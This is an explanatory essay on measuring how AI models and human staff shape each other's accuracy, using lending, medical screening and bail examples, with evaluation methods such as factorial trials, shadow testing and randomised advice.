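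A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

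| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last stages were not statistically significant for either group, but this does not rule out a small loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, and the experience doctors gained during the trial could have hidden a decline.

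Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Both results could be right if doctors become less attentive when they expect to have AI again soon, but regain their attentiveness once it has gone.

Other research is also fairly reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently, though it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of a loss of clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. For now, that study is a good reason to test staff without AI from time to time, but not to assume that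 AI has made them worse.

Beginners may be more at risk, because they can come to rely on a system before they learn to do the work themselves. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which some students used GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat interface did better than a control group while they had it, but worse once they lost it. A tutoring interface to the same model, designed with guidance from teachers, largely prevented this harm in another group.

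The control group makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish comparison. Still, students are supposed to learn to work alone, while a loan officer may work with a model for the rest of her career. She needs her own skill mainly to notice when the model is wrong. If a new officer never develops that skill, the manager who designed her training bears much of the responsibility.

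### Lost skill or lost effort

Heydari separates two changes that can look the same to a manager. In one, staff delegate more and get less practice, so their skill declines and they have more reason to delegate. In the other, they can still find errors but stop looking, because a more accurate model makes checking less worthwhile. Better rewards for checking may restore effort, but lost skill may need practice or retraining. People who stop checking for long enough can also lose the skill.

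Both can make an AI system look more useful than it is. In Heydari's example, people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 to 15.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI | 90 | 85 |
| People alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Apparent benefit of AI to people | 10 | 15 |
| Advantage of the combination over the better of the two alone | 10 | 10 |

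A manager who looked only at the apparent benefit would report that it had grown by half, although performance had fallen both with and without AI. The comparison in the last row avoids this mistake but still does not show the decline. To see the decline, the manager also has to compare today's results with AI against last year's.

The same concern applies to the Polish figures. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI system arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. After adjustment, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, so the system may not have made assisted examinations worse. But if the doctors' unaided performance had declined, comparing only the two later figures would overstate the benefit of introducing AI.

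Testing staff without the model shows what they can do now but, as Heydari notes, not what they could have done if they had never used it, because they would have had different practice. To estimate that, the lender would need a comparable group of officers who had worked without the model throughout.

### Where to spend scarce reviews

The examples so far have mostly shown staff and models making each other worse, but each can also improve the other. Heydari points out that an employee who reviews a model's output may correct today's error, get better at finding errors, and provide a correction that improves the next version of the model. The most useful file to review for correcting today's errors may therefore not be the one the employee or the model would learn most from.

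Heydari simulated an organisation in which every case goes through three stages, such as a technical assessment, a resource assessment and a compliance check. An AI system carries out each stage, and a case succeeds only if all three are correct. Four cases arrive in each period, but specialists can review only one stage of one case in that time.

At the start, each AI system is wrong 40% of the time, and each specialist can correct 40% of the errors she reviews. Each review has a 25% chance of improving the specialist's skill. Each successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI system. The simulation runs for 30 periods. Its score is the number of successful cases minus a deduction for reviews, with later periods given slightly less weight.

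| How the organisation assigns reviews | Successful cases, after costs |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.30 |
| To each stage in turn | 26.60 |
| By the best schedule fixed in advance | 26.62 |
| By the best policy that responds to what people and AI systems have learned | 29.15 |

The responsive policy did almost 11% better than random assignment. The best fixed schedule could not match it, because nobody could know in advance which reviews would lead to an improvement. The gain came mainly from better AI systems. The responsive policy's advantage over the fixed schedule almost disappeared when the AI systems did not learn, but about 40% of it remained when the specialists did not learn.

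A simple rule did almost exactly as well as the responsive policy. It sends the specialist to the stage with the least accurate AI system and breaks ties in favour of the more skilled specialist. Reviews stop once every AI system is as accurate as it can become. In the last period, a review goes ahead only if its immediate benefit exceeds its cost. A manager could follow this rule without running the simulation again.

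But the lender would struggle to follow it. The simulated organisation always knows how accurate each AI system is and how good each specialist is at correcting errors, while the lender's repayment records are late and incomplete. The simulated AI systems also learn only from confirmed corrections. If the lender trained its model on every override, the model would learn from the wrong ones too.

The simulation also leaves out forgetting, so specialists keep their skills however long they go without a review. In a real organisation, a manager who sent every review to the weakest model might have to arrange separate practice for everyone else.

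## Why managers cannot tell whether to train the staff or the model

Unlike Heydari's simulated organisation, the lender's head of credit usually has only one set of results, such as the defaults on loans that the officers and the model both helped choose. When those results are poor, she has to decide whether to train the officers, ask the model team for a better model, or do both.

### Two groups learning from one result

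Suppose the lender wants to approve 70% of applications, but last month it approved 78%. The head of credit sends that figure to the officers and the model team. The officers start refusing 8 more of every 100 applicants. The model team adjusts the model so that it recommends refusing another 8, and the officers follow its recommendations. The approval rate falls to 62%. Both groups decide they were too strict and undo their changes, which returns the rate to 78%. This cycle can continue indefinitely, even though either group's correction would have brought the rate to 70% if the other group had done nothing.

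The groups could also reach the right approval rate for the wrong reason. Each sees that the rate moved 16 points after its own 8-point change, concludes that its changes have twice the intended effect, and corrects by only 4 points next time. The rate reaches 70%, which seems to confirm both groups' conclusions. They will discover their mistake only when one group makes no change and the other's 4-point correction closes half the gap.

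Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this kind of mistake superstitious learning. People feel strongly that they have learned something, but they have misunderstood how their actions affected the result. This can happen even when there is only one learner. In a boom, nearly every borrower repays, so whatever the lender did last year looks wise. In a recession, nothing seems to work, so the lender keeps changing its methods.

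More experience can make the problem worse. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* examined mergers between US banks and found that the more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next one turned out. This effect grew as managers gained experience. It was weaker where banks had systematically written down what they had learned, and where their past deals had been more varied. Mergers are much rarer than loans, but the lender's results are also hard to judge because they arrive late.

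The head of credit is learning too. *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team* (Lounamaa and March, 1987) models a team of two members, who each revise their beliefs about the other from experience, and a coordinator who adjusts how they work together. In the model, learning can greatly improve the team's performance, but the members' biases about who caused a result, errors in reading the results, and simultaneous adjustments by all three often get in the way. If the head of credit moves the 8% cut-off in the same month that the model team releases a new version and the officers return from a course, no one can tell which change affected the results.

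### Remedies and what they cost

Lounamaa and March suggest learning more slowly, making fewer simultaneous changes and adjusting the size of each change. In the approval example, the two groups could each correct a quarter of the gap every month, which would shrink it from 8 points to 4 and then to 2. Or they could take turns, and the first group would close the gap by itself.

Making changes less often matters most when results arrive late. Levitt and March warn that an organisation making frequent small changes is likely to drift at random, because it alters each situation before understanding it. The lender is in this position because it retrains its model every month. Keeping one version for longer would give the lender more evidence about that version, but less about any alternative.

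Another remedy is to give the officer and the model separate feedback. If the officer enters a provisional decision before she sees the model's score, a reviewer can grade her judgement and the model's recommendation independently. These grades don't measure how well she combines the two, and an officer with excellent judgement may still be bad at deciding when to trust a model.

The two groups could also share more information. In *Coordinated Exploration*, Knudsen and Srikanth (2014) simulated pairs of specialists working on a problem like designing a windmill, where one engineer chooses the material and the other the shape of the blades. Each had 64 options, which made 4,096 possible designs, and only two small clusters of designs performed well. The specialists saw only how well the joint design performed. If one held a mistaken belief and the design failed, the other couldn't tell who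 was wrong and might abandon a correct belief. Knudsen and Srikanth call this mutual confusion.

Sharing knowledge reduced the confusion, but it also led the specialists to settle too early on the few options they both understood. When they learned more slowly or shared less, they kept searching broadly, but the confusion returned. Officers and engineers who meet every week might similarly agree on how to treat bakeries and restaurants, but never find out whether the lender could profit from businesses that neither group knows well.

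### Two changes that fail separately

Changing one thing at a time gives the clearest feedback but can hide the best option. Suppose reviewers recheck enough files to measure the accuracy of the lender's final decisions under four arrangements.

| | Untrained officers | Trained officers |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 80% | 81% |
| **Retrained model** | 79% | 88% |

This pattern may arise because the retrained model flags applications that it can't classify reliably. Untrained officers would treat the flag as a reason to refuse, and so turn away some sound businesses. The course teaches officers how to investigate doubtful applications, but with the old model they wouldn't know which ones are doubtful. Trained officers using the new model would know which applications to investigate and how to do it.

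A careful manager might never discover that retraining the model and training the staff work better together. Suppose she tries the retrained model in spring, sees accuracy fall by a point and goes back to the old one. In autumn she pays for the staff course, sees accuracy rise by a point and decides that it wasn't worth the money. Both results are correct, but she has tested each change only on its own, so she misses the 8 points that making both would have added.

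She probably could not measure the one-point differences reliably. To have a good chance of telling 80% from 81%, she would need about 25,000 rechecked files under each arrangement, which is two years of applications. She could tell 80% from 88% with a few hundred. A factorial trial, which tests all four combinations, would show her both the gain and that it depends on making the two changes together.

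In practice, the effects of changes to models and to staff can depend on each other. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. When the AI explained its answers and people also learned whether their decisions had been right, people and AI together tended to outperform whichever was better alone. When people got explanations without that feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. This is probably because people need feedback to learn to recognise when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

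The studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that feedback caused the different results. But the comparison suggests that a lender shouldn't reject explanations after testing them on officers who never find out how their loans performed.

Staff skill can also affect how well the model learns. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviews 12 papers on training and AI literacy and concludes that workers must learn to give an AI system useful feedback, and that their ability to do so determines whether the system improves or stagnates. If the lender retrains its model on officers' corrections, part of the benefit of training the officers will appear months later as a better model, and a manager who judges the course by the officers' next hundred files will miss it.

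### Who earned the eight points?

Suppose the lender makes both changes, accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, and the head of credit wants to divide responsibility for the gain between the model team and the people who trained the officers. A common method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It averages how much each change adds to accuracy over every order in which the changes could be made.

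| Order | Added by the model | Added by staff training |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then staff | −1 | +9 |
| Staff first, then model | +7 | +1 |
| **Average (Shapley share)** | **3** | **5** |

The shares add up to the full 8 points and don't depend on which change came first, so they are a reasonable basis for splitting a bonus after the work is done.

The points credited to training the officers and to retraining the model are a poor guide to what the lender should do next. A manager with the old model and untrained officers might see 5 points credited to training and only 3 to the model, and pay for training alone, but she would gain just 1 point. Retraining the model would add 7 points, rather than 3, if her officers had already taken the course, and would do harm if they hadn't.

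Another lender could have the same shares for a different reason. Suppose its accuracy starts at 80% and would be 83% with only the model retrained, 85% with only the staff trained and 88% with both. The Shapley shares are again 3 and 5, but here training the staff alone does add 5 points. The shares don't show how the changes affect each other, and that interaction accounts for the first lender's entire gain. To choose between the changes, a manager needs the four accuracy figures and the cost of each change.

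### Counting the same evidence twice

The model and the officers can also work badly together because they use the same information. For example, an officer might give a bakery +5 points for a new contract with a hotel, −1 for late payments to a supplier and −2 for falling sales. The total is +2, so she should approve the loan.

The old model uses only the late payments, so its advice amounts to −1. If the officer adds this to her own total of +2, she gets +1 and still approves. The new model also uses the falling sales, so its advice amounts to −3. She now gets −1 and refuses. The new model uses more evidence than the old one, but her own total already included all of it, so adding the model's advice counts it twice.

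Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when it makes AI advice harmful. They describe a worker who adds up the evidence for and against an answer:

Worker's total = her own evidence + trust × the AI system's evidence

Trust is 1 if a worker gives the AI system's evidence full weight and 0.5 if she gives it half. Overlap is the share of that evidence she already has. A worker who correctly allows for overlap never does worse with the AI system than without it, but one who ignores it can do worse if overlap is greater than 1 − trust ÷ 2. With full trust, this can happen when she already has more than half of the AI system's evidence.

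The table shows the results of their formulas for a worker who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone, trusts the AI system fully and already has 90% of the system's evidence.

| AI system alone | Worker with the AI system | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% | Worker alone |
| 65% | 75.1% | Worker alone |
| 76% | 76.6% | The two together |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | AI system alone |

Replacing the 59% system with the 65% one makes this worker slightly less accurate, although the system is better and she works as before. With full trust and these figures, bad advice always lowers her accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss is larger if she gives the AI system's evidence more weight than her own.

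If this worker gave the advice half weight, she would lose less from double counting, and the system would start to help at about 71% accuracy instead of 74%. But she would also gain less from a strong system. A course that taught all staff to trust the AI system more could therefore help one branch and harm another.

For Kong and colleagues, the right remedy depends on the cause of the loss.

| What the organisation finds | What should help |
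|---|---|
| Staff count shared evidence twice | Train the model to supply facts that staff lack |
| Staff give a strong model too little weight | Help staff learn how far to trust it |
| The model is too weak to add anything useful | Withhold its advice |
| The model alone does better than the two together | Let it decide alone |

The first remedy can work even if the model alone becomes no more accurate, whereas the last is based only on accuracy. For example, a lender whose officers already study each applicant's accounts might gain more from a model that analyses local property records than from one that reads accounts better.

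An organisation can find the cause by giving the same people advice from two AI systems, one of which repeats more of what they already know. People who allow for the overlap will give that system less weight, while people who ignore it will treat both alike. The lender has a new model version every month, but versions that use the same application form may overlap about equally with what the officers know, which would make them a poor test.

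Kong and colleagues applied their method to an experiment called ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer from one of two language models and could then change their own. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI advice, but they gave the advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
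|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Workers with the AI system | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Change if a simple rule had decided when to follow it | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

The rule in the last row compared the worker's confidence with the AI system's record on that question and chose the answer more likely to be right. It would have helped with GPT-4o, the stronger system, because workers rejected too much of its good advice. It would have hurt with the weaker Llama system, probably because workers could spot some of the system's mistakes by reading its reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

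The experiment is good evidence that people can undervalue strong advice, but it provides little evidence about double counting. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. These workers trusted the advice so little that double counting could have made them do worse than they did alone only if the overlap had been above about 86%. The data also rule out workers ignoring the overlap completely. A loan officer and a credit model that read the same application form probably share far more evidence. Double counting may therefore matter more at a lender, but the lender would have to measure it.

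### Who should go first?

If the officers and the model build on each other's work, the order in which they work may matter too. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) simulates this with two simple decision-makers. Each takes a series of steps that turn out well or badly, and the next step depends on how recent ones went. The "AI" weights all the steps it remembers equally, while the "human" gives more weight to recent ones.

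Suppose three good steps are followed by two bad ones. The AI's average is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so its next step is good. The human's weighted average is 0.4, so the next step is bad. The AI therefore tends to continue whatever pattern it inherits, good or bad, while the human changes course more easily.

The best order depended on how well the human had done.

| Arrangement | Result |
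|---|---|
| A successful human goes first, then the AI | The best results of all, because the AI continues the good work |
| The AI goes first, then a human | Gains shrink as the human has to take in more of the AI's work |
| An unsuccessful human goes first, then the AI | The AI does better by ignoring the human's work and choosing at random |
| Both work separately | Best when the AI's task has about five times as many steps as the human's, and each human step depends on few earlier ones |

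When the AI went first, it produced over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human then used, even in the more favourable settings. This is a reason to question the common practice of having an AI system generate many options and a person pick one.

Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the idea on real data, predicting how share prices reacted to 33,860 mergers and acquisitions. In one approach, an expert chose a few relevant facts about each deal and an algorithm then refined the prediction. In another, the algorithm first searched all the available facts and their combinations, and a statistical filter then removed the less useful ones. On later deals, nine of the ten expert-first versions did better than the algorithm-first one, but only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. Every approach did slightly worse than predicting the past average.

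This is of limited help to a manager deciding where to spend money. The study concerns the order of work within a task, and a good first step in a task isn't necessarily a good first investment. Its joint score is the average of the two decision-makers' scores, so it cannot reproduce a case like the lender's, where two changes together achieve something neither achieves alone. The simulated AI also works by averaging past steps, which real AI systems don't do.

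The simulation supports Sühr and colleagues' advice to check how good staff decisions are before training a model on them. If the lender's officers judge applications badly, the lender should train them first or find better data for the model.

### Skills that can leave and models that can spread

A manager who knew the effect of each change would still have to compare the costs. Suppose a training course costs $2,000 per loan officer, and an equally useful improvement to the model costs $100,000. A lender with 40 officers would pay $80,000 for the course, so training is cheaper. A lender with 400 officers would pay $800,000, so improving the model is cheaper, because every officer can use the same improved model.

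Trained officers can also resign. If a quarter of them leave each year, the smaller lender must spend another $20,000 a year training replacements, and a competitor may benefit from the original course. Improvements to the model remain when staff leave, though later retraining can undo them. If a vendor owns the model, it may also sell the improvements to the lender's competitors.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents an economic theory of this choice. In the theory, the AI system outperforms the employee when it works, but it sometimes fails, and then she has to do the work alone. Involving her in the work lowers output today but maintains the skill the employer will need when the system fails.

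A more reliable system makes this skill harder to maintain, because the employee gets less practice at working alone. Singh and colleagues measure her involvement on a scale from 0, where the employer leaves everything to the AI system, to 1, where she takes part fully. With the rates of learning and forgetting from one of their examples, she needs an involvement of about 0.55 to keep her skill if the system fails half the time, and about 0.86 if it fails a tenth of the time. Yet the employer then has less reason to pay for her involvement, because it needs her skill less often.

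In this theory, an employer whose staff cannot leave invests most in the least skilled, because they improve most for a given amount of practice. This may change when staff can leave. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that employers in a competitive market won't pay for skills that are useful everywhere, because they would have to raise trained workers' wages to keep them. But jobs that build skills also attract workers, especially those who are already fairly skilled. If workers value skill-building enough, competition for them could lead an employer to invest more in skills overall, and to favour its better staff over the least skilled.

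This is a theory without data of its own, and it considers only employees who are less capable than the AI system. It still gives the lender a reason to ask what officers want from the job before assuming that they will leave and the money spent training them will be lost.

### The month when the model fails

Routine results can make it look wasteful to keep staff able to work without the model. Suppose the lender could keep its officers in practice by having them decide some applications alone, but would make 10 fewer correct decisions a month as a result. Once a year, the model breaks down and the officers have to handle 500 applications without it. Officers who have kept in practice get 80% of these right, and those who haven't get 50%.

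Practice loses the lender 120 correct decisions a year and gains it 150, so it is worthwhile. But eleven of the twelve monthly reports show only the loss. A manager who cancelled the practice sessions would appear to have improved the lender's accuracy, and might have been promoted before the breakdown. If the model became more reliable and its breakdowns affected only 100 applications a year, practice would gain only 30 correct decisions. Cancelling it would then be sensible on these figures, but the monthly results would look the same in both cases.

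*The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole generations of staff. AI raises short-term output whether or not people are still learning, and companies save on wages either way, so managers cannot detect a loss of skill from either figure. Employers could track how well staff work without AI and how long it would take to rebuild their skills, but ordinary management accounts don't include these measures.

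Clients may find it just as hard to see the difference. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, points out that once an AI system writes as well as an expert, a fluent report no longer shows whether the professional who signed it could have caught an error. A firm could prove its skill by promising to pay for mistakes, since a firm that catches more errors expects to pay less often. In Bauer's theory, insurers can help make such promises believable, but only if they check whether the firm has kept its people in practice, for example by looking at training logs and staff rosters. Offering more cover alone does not widen the range of work over which clients can tell skilled firms from unskilled ones.

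A lender that lets its officers' skills fade may find the decision hard to reverse. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a population of people who copy their more successful peers, gain skill by working alone and lose it by relying on AI. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, could leave people dependent on it after the advantage ended. Two populations with the same average skill and the same use of AI could also end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people were among those using it. This too is a theory, but it suggests that a manager cannot tell from average skill alone whether she could still reverse her decision.

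### Two budgets, two wrong answers

Many organisations fund staff training and models from separate budgets, each run by a different manager. At the lender with the four accuracy figures, this split could lead to bad advice even if both managers were honest and competent.

Before the organisation makes either change, the head of the model team tests the retrained model with untrained officers and reports a loss of 1 point. The head of training tests the course with the old model and reports a gain of 1 point. Each follows good testing practice by keeping everything outside their own department the same, and neither finds a good reason to spend the money.

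If the lender makes both changes anyway, the same method produces the opposite error. The model team compares 88% with the 81% that trained officers achieved using the old model, and credits the new model with 7 points. The training department compares 88% with the 79% that untrained officers achieved using the new model, and credits the training with 9 points. These claims add up to 16 points, but the total improvement was only 8.

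| | Model team's estimate | Training department's estimate | Sum of the two | True joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | −1 | +1 | 0 | 8 |
| After both changes | +7 | +9 | 16 | 8 |

Managers who want to protect their budgets will make it harder to tell whether to train the staff or the model. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Supporters of a policy also tend to take its failure as a sign that the organisation didn't pursue it hard enough. After a bad year, the model team may ask for more data and the training department for a longer course, and the same defaults will seem to support both requests.

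Improvements to the model can also be easier to measure than the effects of training. The model team can run a new version on thousands of old files in an afternoon and report its accuracy to a decimal place. The training department may have little more than the officers' opinions of the course until they have decided enough new cases to show whether it worked. A finance director who funds whatever has the clearest evidence will favour the model, even if training would do more good.

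Costs and benefits may also fall on different budgets. If training teaches officers to write better reasons for their overrides, the training department pays for it but the model team gets the better data. A new version of the model may let the model team report higher accuracy but make the advice harder to check, so that the training department has to pay for another course. Each manager can stay within budget and meet every target while the lender's decisions get worse.

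Neither of them can fairly be held accountable for missing the 8 points, because neither had the authority to test both changes together. The person to ask at this lender is whoever controls both budgets, who may be too senior to have ever seen a loan file.

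## Tests that separate the model's contribution from the employee's

A manager who controls the budgets for training officers and improving the model can find out which to spend on, but she has to change who sees what information and when. The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding, and each addresses a question that the earlier ones leave open.

### Asking the officer first

If the officer enters a provisional decision before the model's recommendation appears, the lender can see how she responds when the two conflict.

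In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People and AI systems disagreed in about a third of cases. People switched to the AI system's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the system was wrong.

Independent judgements also let an organisation estimate how other arrangements would have performed. Berger and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a second person, who had not seen the AI system's answer, had settled each disagreement. Accuracy would have been about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people received advice. The second person would have been needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. They would have let through more of the AI system's errors, but overall accuracy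 would still have been higher because the AI systems were right 77% of the time.

This test assumes that the officer puts normal effort into her first answer, although she knows she can change it. Answering first may also not change the final decision much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on predicting rearrest in which accuracy did not clearly differ between people who answered before seeing the advice and people who saw it straight away. But the participants were online workers, not professionals with a caseload.

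The lender might ask for provisional decisions on only a random sample of files, because an extra minute on each of 1,000 files a month adds up to about 17 hours. The delay does not harm a loan applicant, but a hospital should not hide an urgent alarm until the doctor has made a provisional decision. Staff should also know who will read their provisional decisions, or they may write them defensively.

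### Running the new version silently

Before releasing a new version, the model team can run it on live applications without showing anyone the results. Engineers call this shadow testing. It shows where the new version would have given different advice.

If the two versions disagree on 50 of 1,000 files, reviewers can concentrate on those 50. They could then spot a shift in the model's errors, like the earlier shift to seasonal businesses, before it leads the officers to make mistakes.

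The test assumes that the silent version receives the same inputs it would in use and that nobody acts on its output, so the test cannot show how officers would respond to the new advice. *A Modeling Approach for Measuring the Performance of a Human-AI Collaborative Process* (2022) simulated a fictitious company that used machine learning to improve its forecasts, and found that a narrow assessment missed problems that appeared only when the whole process was examined.

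Shadow testing requires little beyond computing and reviewers' time, but a lender must still wait a year for repayment records, which cover only the loans it made. Shadow testing also raises an ethical problem, because somebody may ignore a correct warning. A child-welfare agency should decide in advance which silent warnings staff will act on, even though each intervention weakens the test slightly.

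### Randomising who sees the advice

The lender can test whether the advice helps by hiding it from the officer on randomly chosen files. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how to interpret the results when many outcomes are missing. They developed the method for bail decisions, but it also works for loans.

Suppose the lender runs the test on 2,000 applications and waits a year.

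| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 690 | 660 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 40 |
| Refused | 280 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But chance decided which files came with advice, so both groups should contain about the same number of sound applicants. Officers who saw the advice approved 30 more of them, so they must also have wrongly refused 30 fewer. The lender can therefore calculate the change in errors without knowing the total number of errors in either group:

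Change in errors = change in bad loans made − change in good loans made

In this example, the change in errors is −10 − 30 = −40, or 40 fewer errors per 1,000 files. The method can also give more weight to one kind of error. If a default wipes out the profit on 11.5 good loans, the advice was worth the profit on 145 good loans.

Besides randomisation, the test requires that the advice affect repayment only through the officer's decision. This fails if she tells a borrower about a poor score and the borrower then changes plans. The advice on one file must also leave her decisions on other files unchanged. An officer who sees the advice on half her files may learn how the model scores borrowers and apply that to the rest, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce this problem.

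### A trial with a bail judge

Their data come from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge saw the recommendation. The table shows the first 1,891 cases they analysed.

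| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose release, algorithm favoured bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, algorithm favoured release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the algorithm about 75% of the time after seeing its recommendation and about 70% of the time without seeing it. Someone who knew only the first figure might hold the algorithm responsible for three-quarters of the decisions, although seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

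The recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. A decision counted as wrong if the judge released someone who was later rearrested, or required bail from someone who would not have been rearrested.

The algorithm's error rate is harder to estimate because it never decided a case alone. The records cover what people did after the judge released them, even when the algorithm had favoured bail, but not what people given bail would have done if the judge had followed the algorithm's recommendation to release them. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data. Across that whole range, the algorithm would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge.

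Whether that makes the judge better depends on how much each error matters. For new offences, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an offence. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. They also used the same records to test the language model Llama 3, which had taken no part in the trial. Given the facts about each person, it too was harsher than the judge.

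These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. They concern one county and a simple scoring formula, so they are weak evidence about a lender's model. The method is more widely useful, partly because it never requires a machine to decide alone, which the law may forbid.

A randomised trial costs the organisation whatever it loses by withholding the model's good advice. In the lending example, that is the profit on 145 good loans for every 1,000 files. The people affected may lose more than the organisation does, so randomising is fair only while it is uncertain whether the advice helps. Somebody should have the authority to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

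### Crossing the model with the training

A trial that hides the model's advice shows whether this month's model helps officers with their present skills, but not whether a better model would help trained officers more. To find that out, the lender needs a factorial trial that tests the current model and a better one, each with and without officer training. Such a trial would have revealed the eight-point gain from improving the model and training the officers together.

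The main assumption is that the groups stay separate. Trained officers may pass on what they learned to untrained ones, which would make the course look less effective. Putting everyone in a branch in the same group helps, but leaves fewer independent units to compare. With 40 officers and four combinations, each combination has ten people, so one exceptional officer could sway the result however many files she handles. The lender could switch each officer between model versions from file to file, but then officers would struggle to learn where either version tends to be wrong.

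The trial also needs a lot of data. Measuring how much the training changes the effect of the model takes about four times as many files as measuring the average effect of either change with the same precision. Allowing for differences between officers would take even more.

Officers also need feedback to learn when to trust the model, and they will get none if the trial ends before any loans have matured. Reviewers could give them quicker feedback by rechecking a sample of files.

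Some applicants will face a combination the lender suspects is worse, so the lender should exclude any combination it already knows to be harmful. The officers did not choose their groups either, so comparing their bonuses across groups would be unfair. If the course works, the lender should offer it to everyone afterwards.

### When the whole arrangement works

Organisations more often compare one complete arrangement with another. The largest such test of AI in cancer screening is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial compared the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with one in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

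| | Two radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The new arrangement produced no more false alarms than the old one, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be due to chance. These results are very good evidence for a hospital choosing between the two arrangements.

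The trial is much less helpful to a hospital that has adopted the AI system and wants to improve. The gain may have come from the marks on the images, from the scores, from sending risky cases to two readers, or from radiologists having more time for each case. If a radiologist working alone misses a cancer in a low-scoring image, the trial cannot show whether a second reader would have caught it, or whether the hospital should train its radiologists or change the score that triggers a second reading. To find out, researchers would have to vary the parts separately, for example by hiding the marks on half the images.

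### Wrong amount or wrong files

An officer can get too little from a model because she follows it too often or too rarely, or because she follows it about the right number of times but on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues show how to separate the losses from these two errors.

Take 100 files on which the officer's provisional decision conflicts with the model's recommendation. Reviewers establish who was right.

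| | Officer right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 young businesses | 35 | 15 |
| 50 established businesses | 5 | 45 |

Always following the model would give 60 correct decisions. The best policy is to trust the officer on young businesses and the model on established ones, which gives 80. If the officer follows the model on 70 files without regard to the age of the business, she will make 54 correct decisions overall, on average.

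Guo and colleagues then ask how well someone could do while following the model on exactly 70 files. The best choice is to follow it on all 50 established businesses and 20 of the young ones, which gives 72 correct decisions.

| Loss | Calculation | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| From following the model too often (reliance loss) | 80 − 72 | 8 |
| From following it on the wrong files (discrimination loss) | 72 − 54 | 18 |

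They express each loss as a fraction of the best policy's gain over the better of the two parties alone. That gain is 20 decisions here, so the fractions are 0.4 and 0.9.

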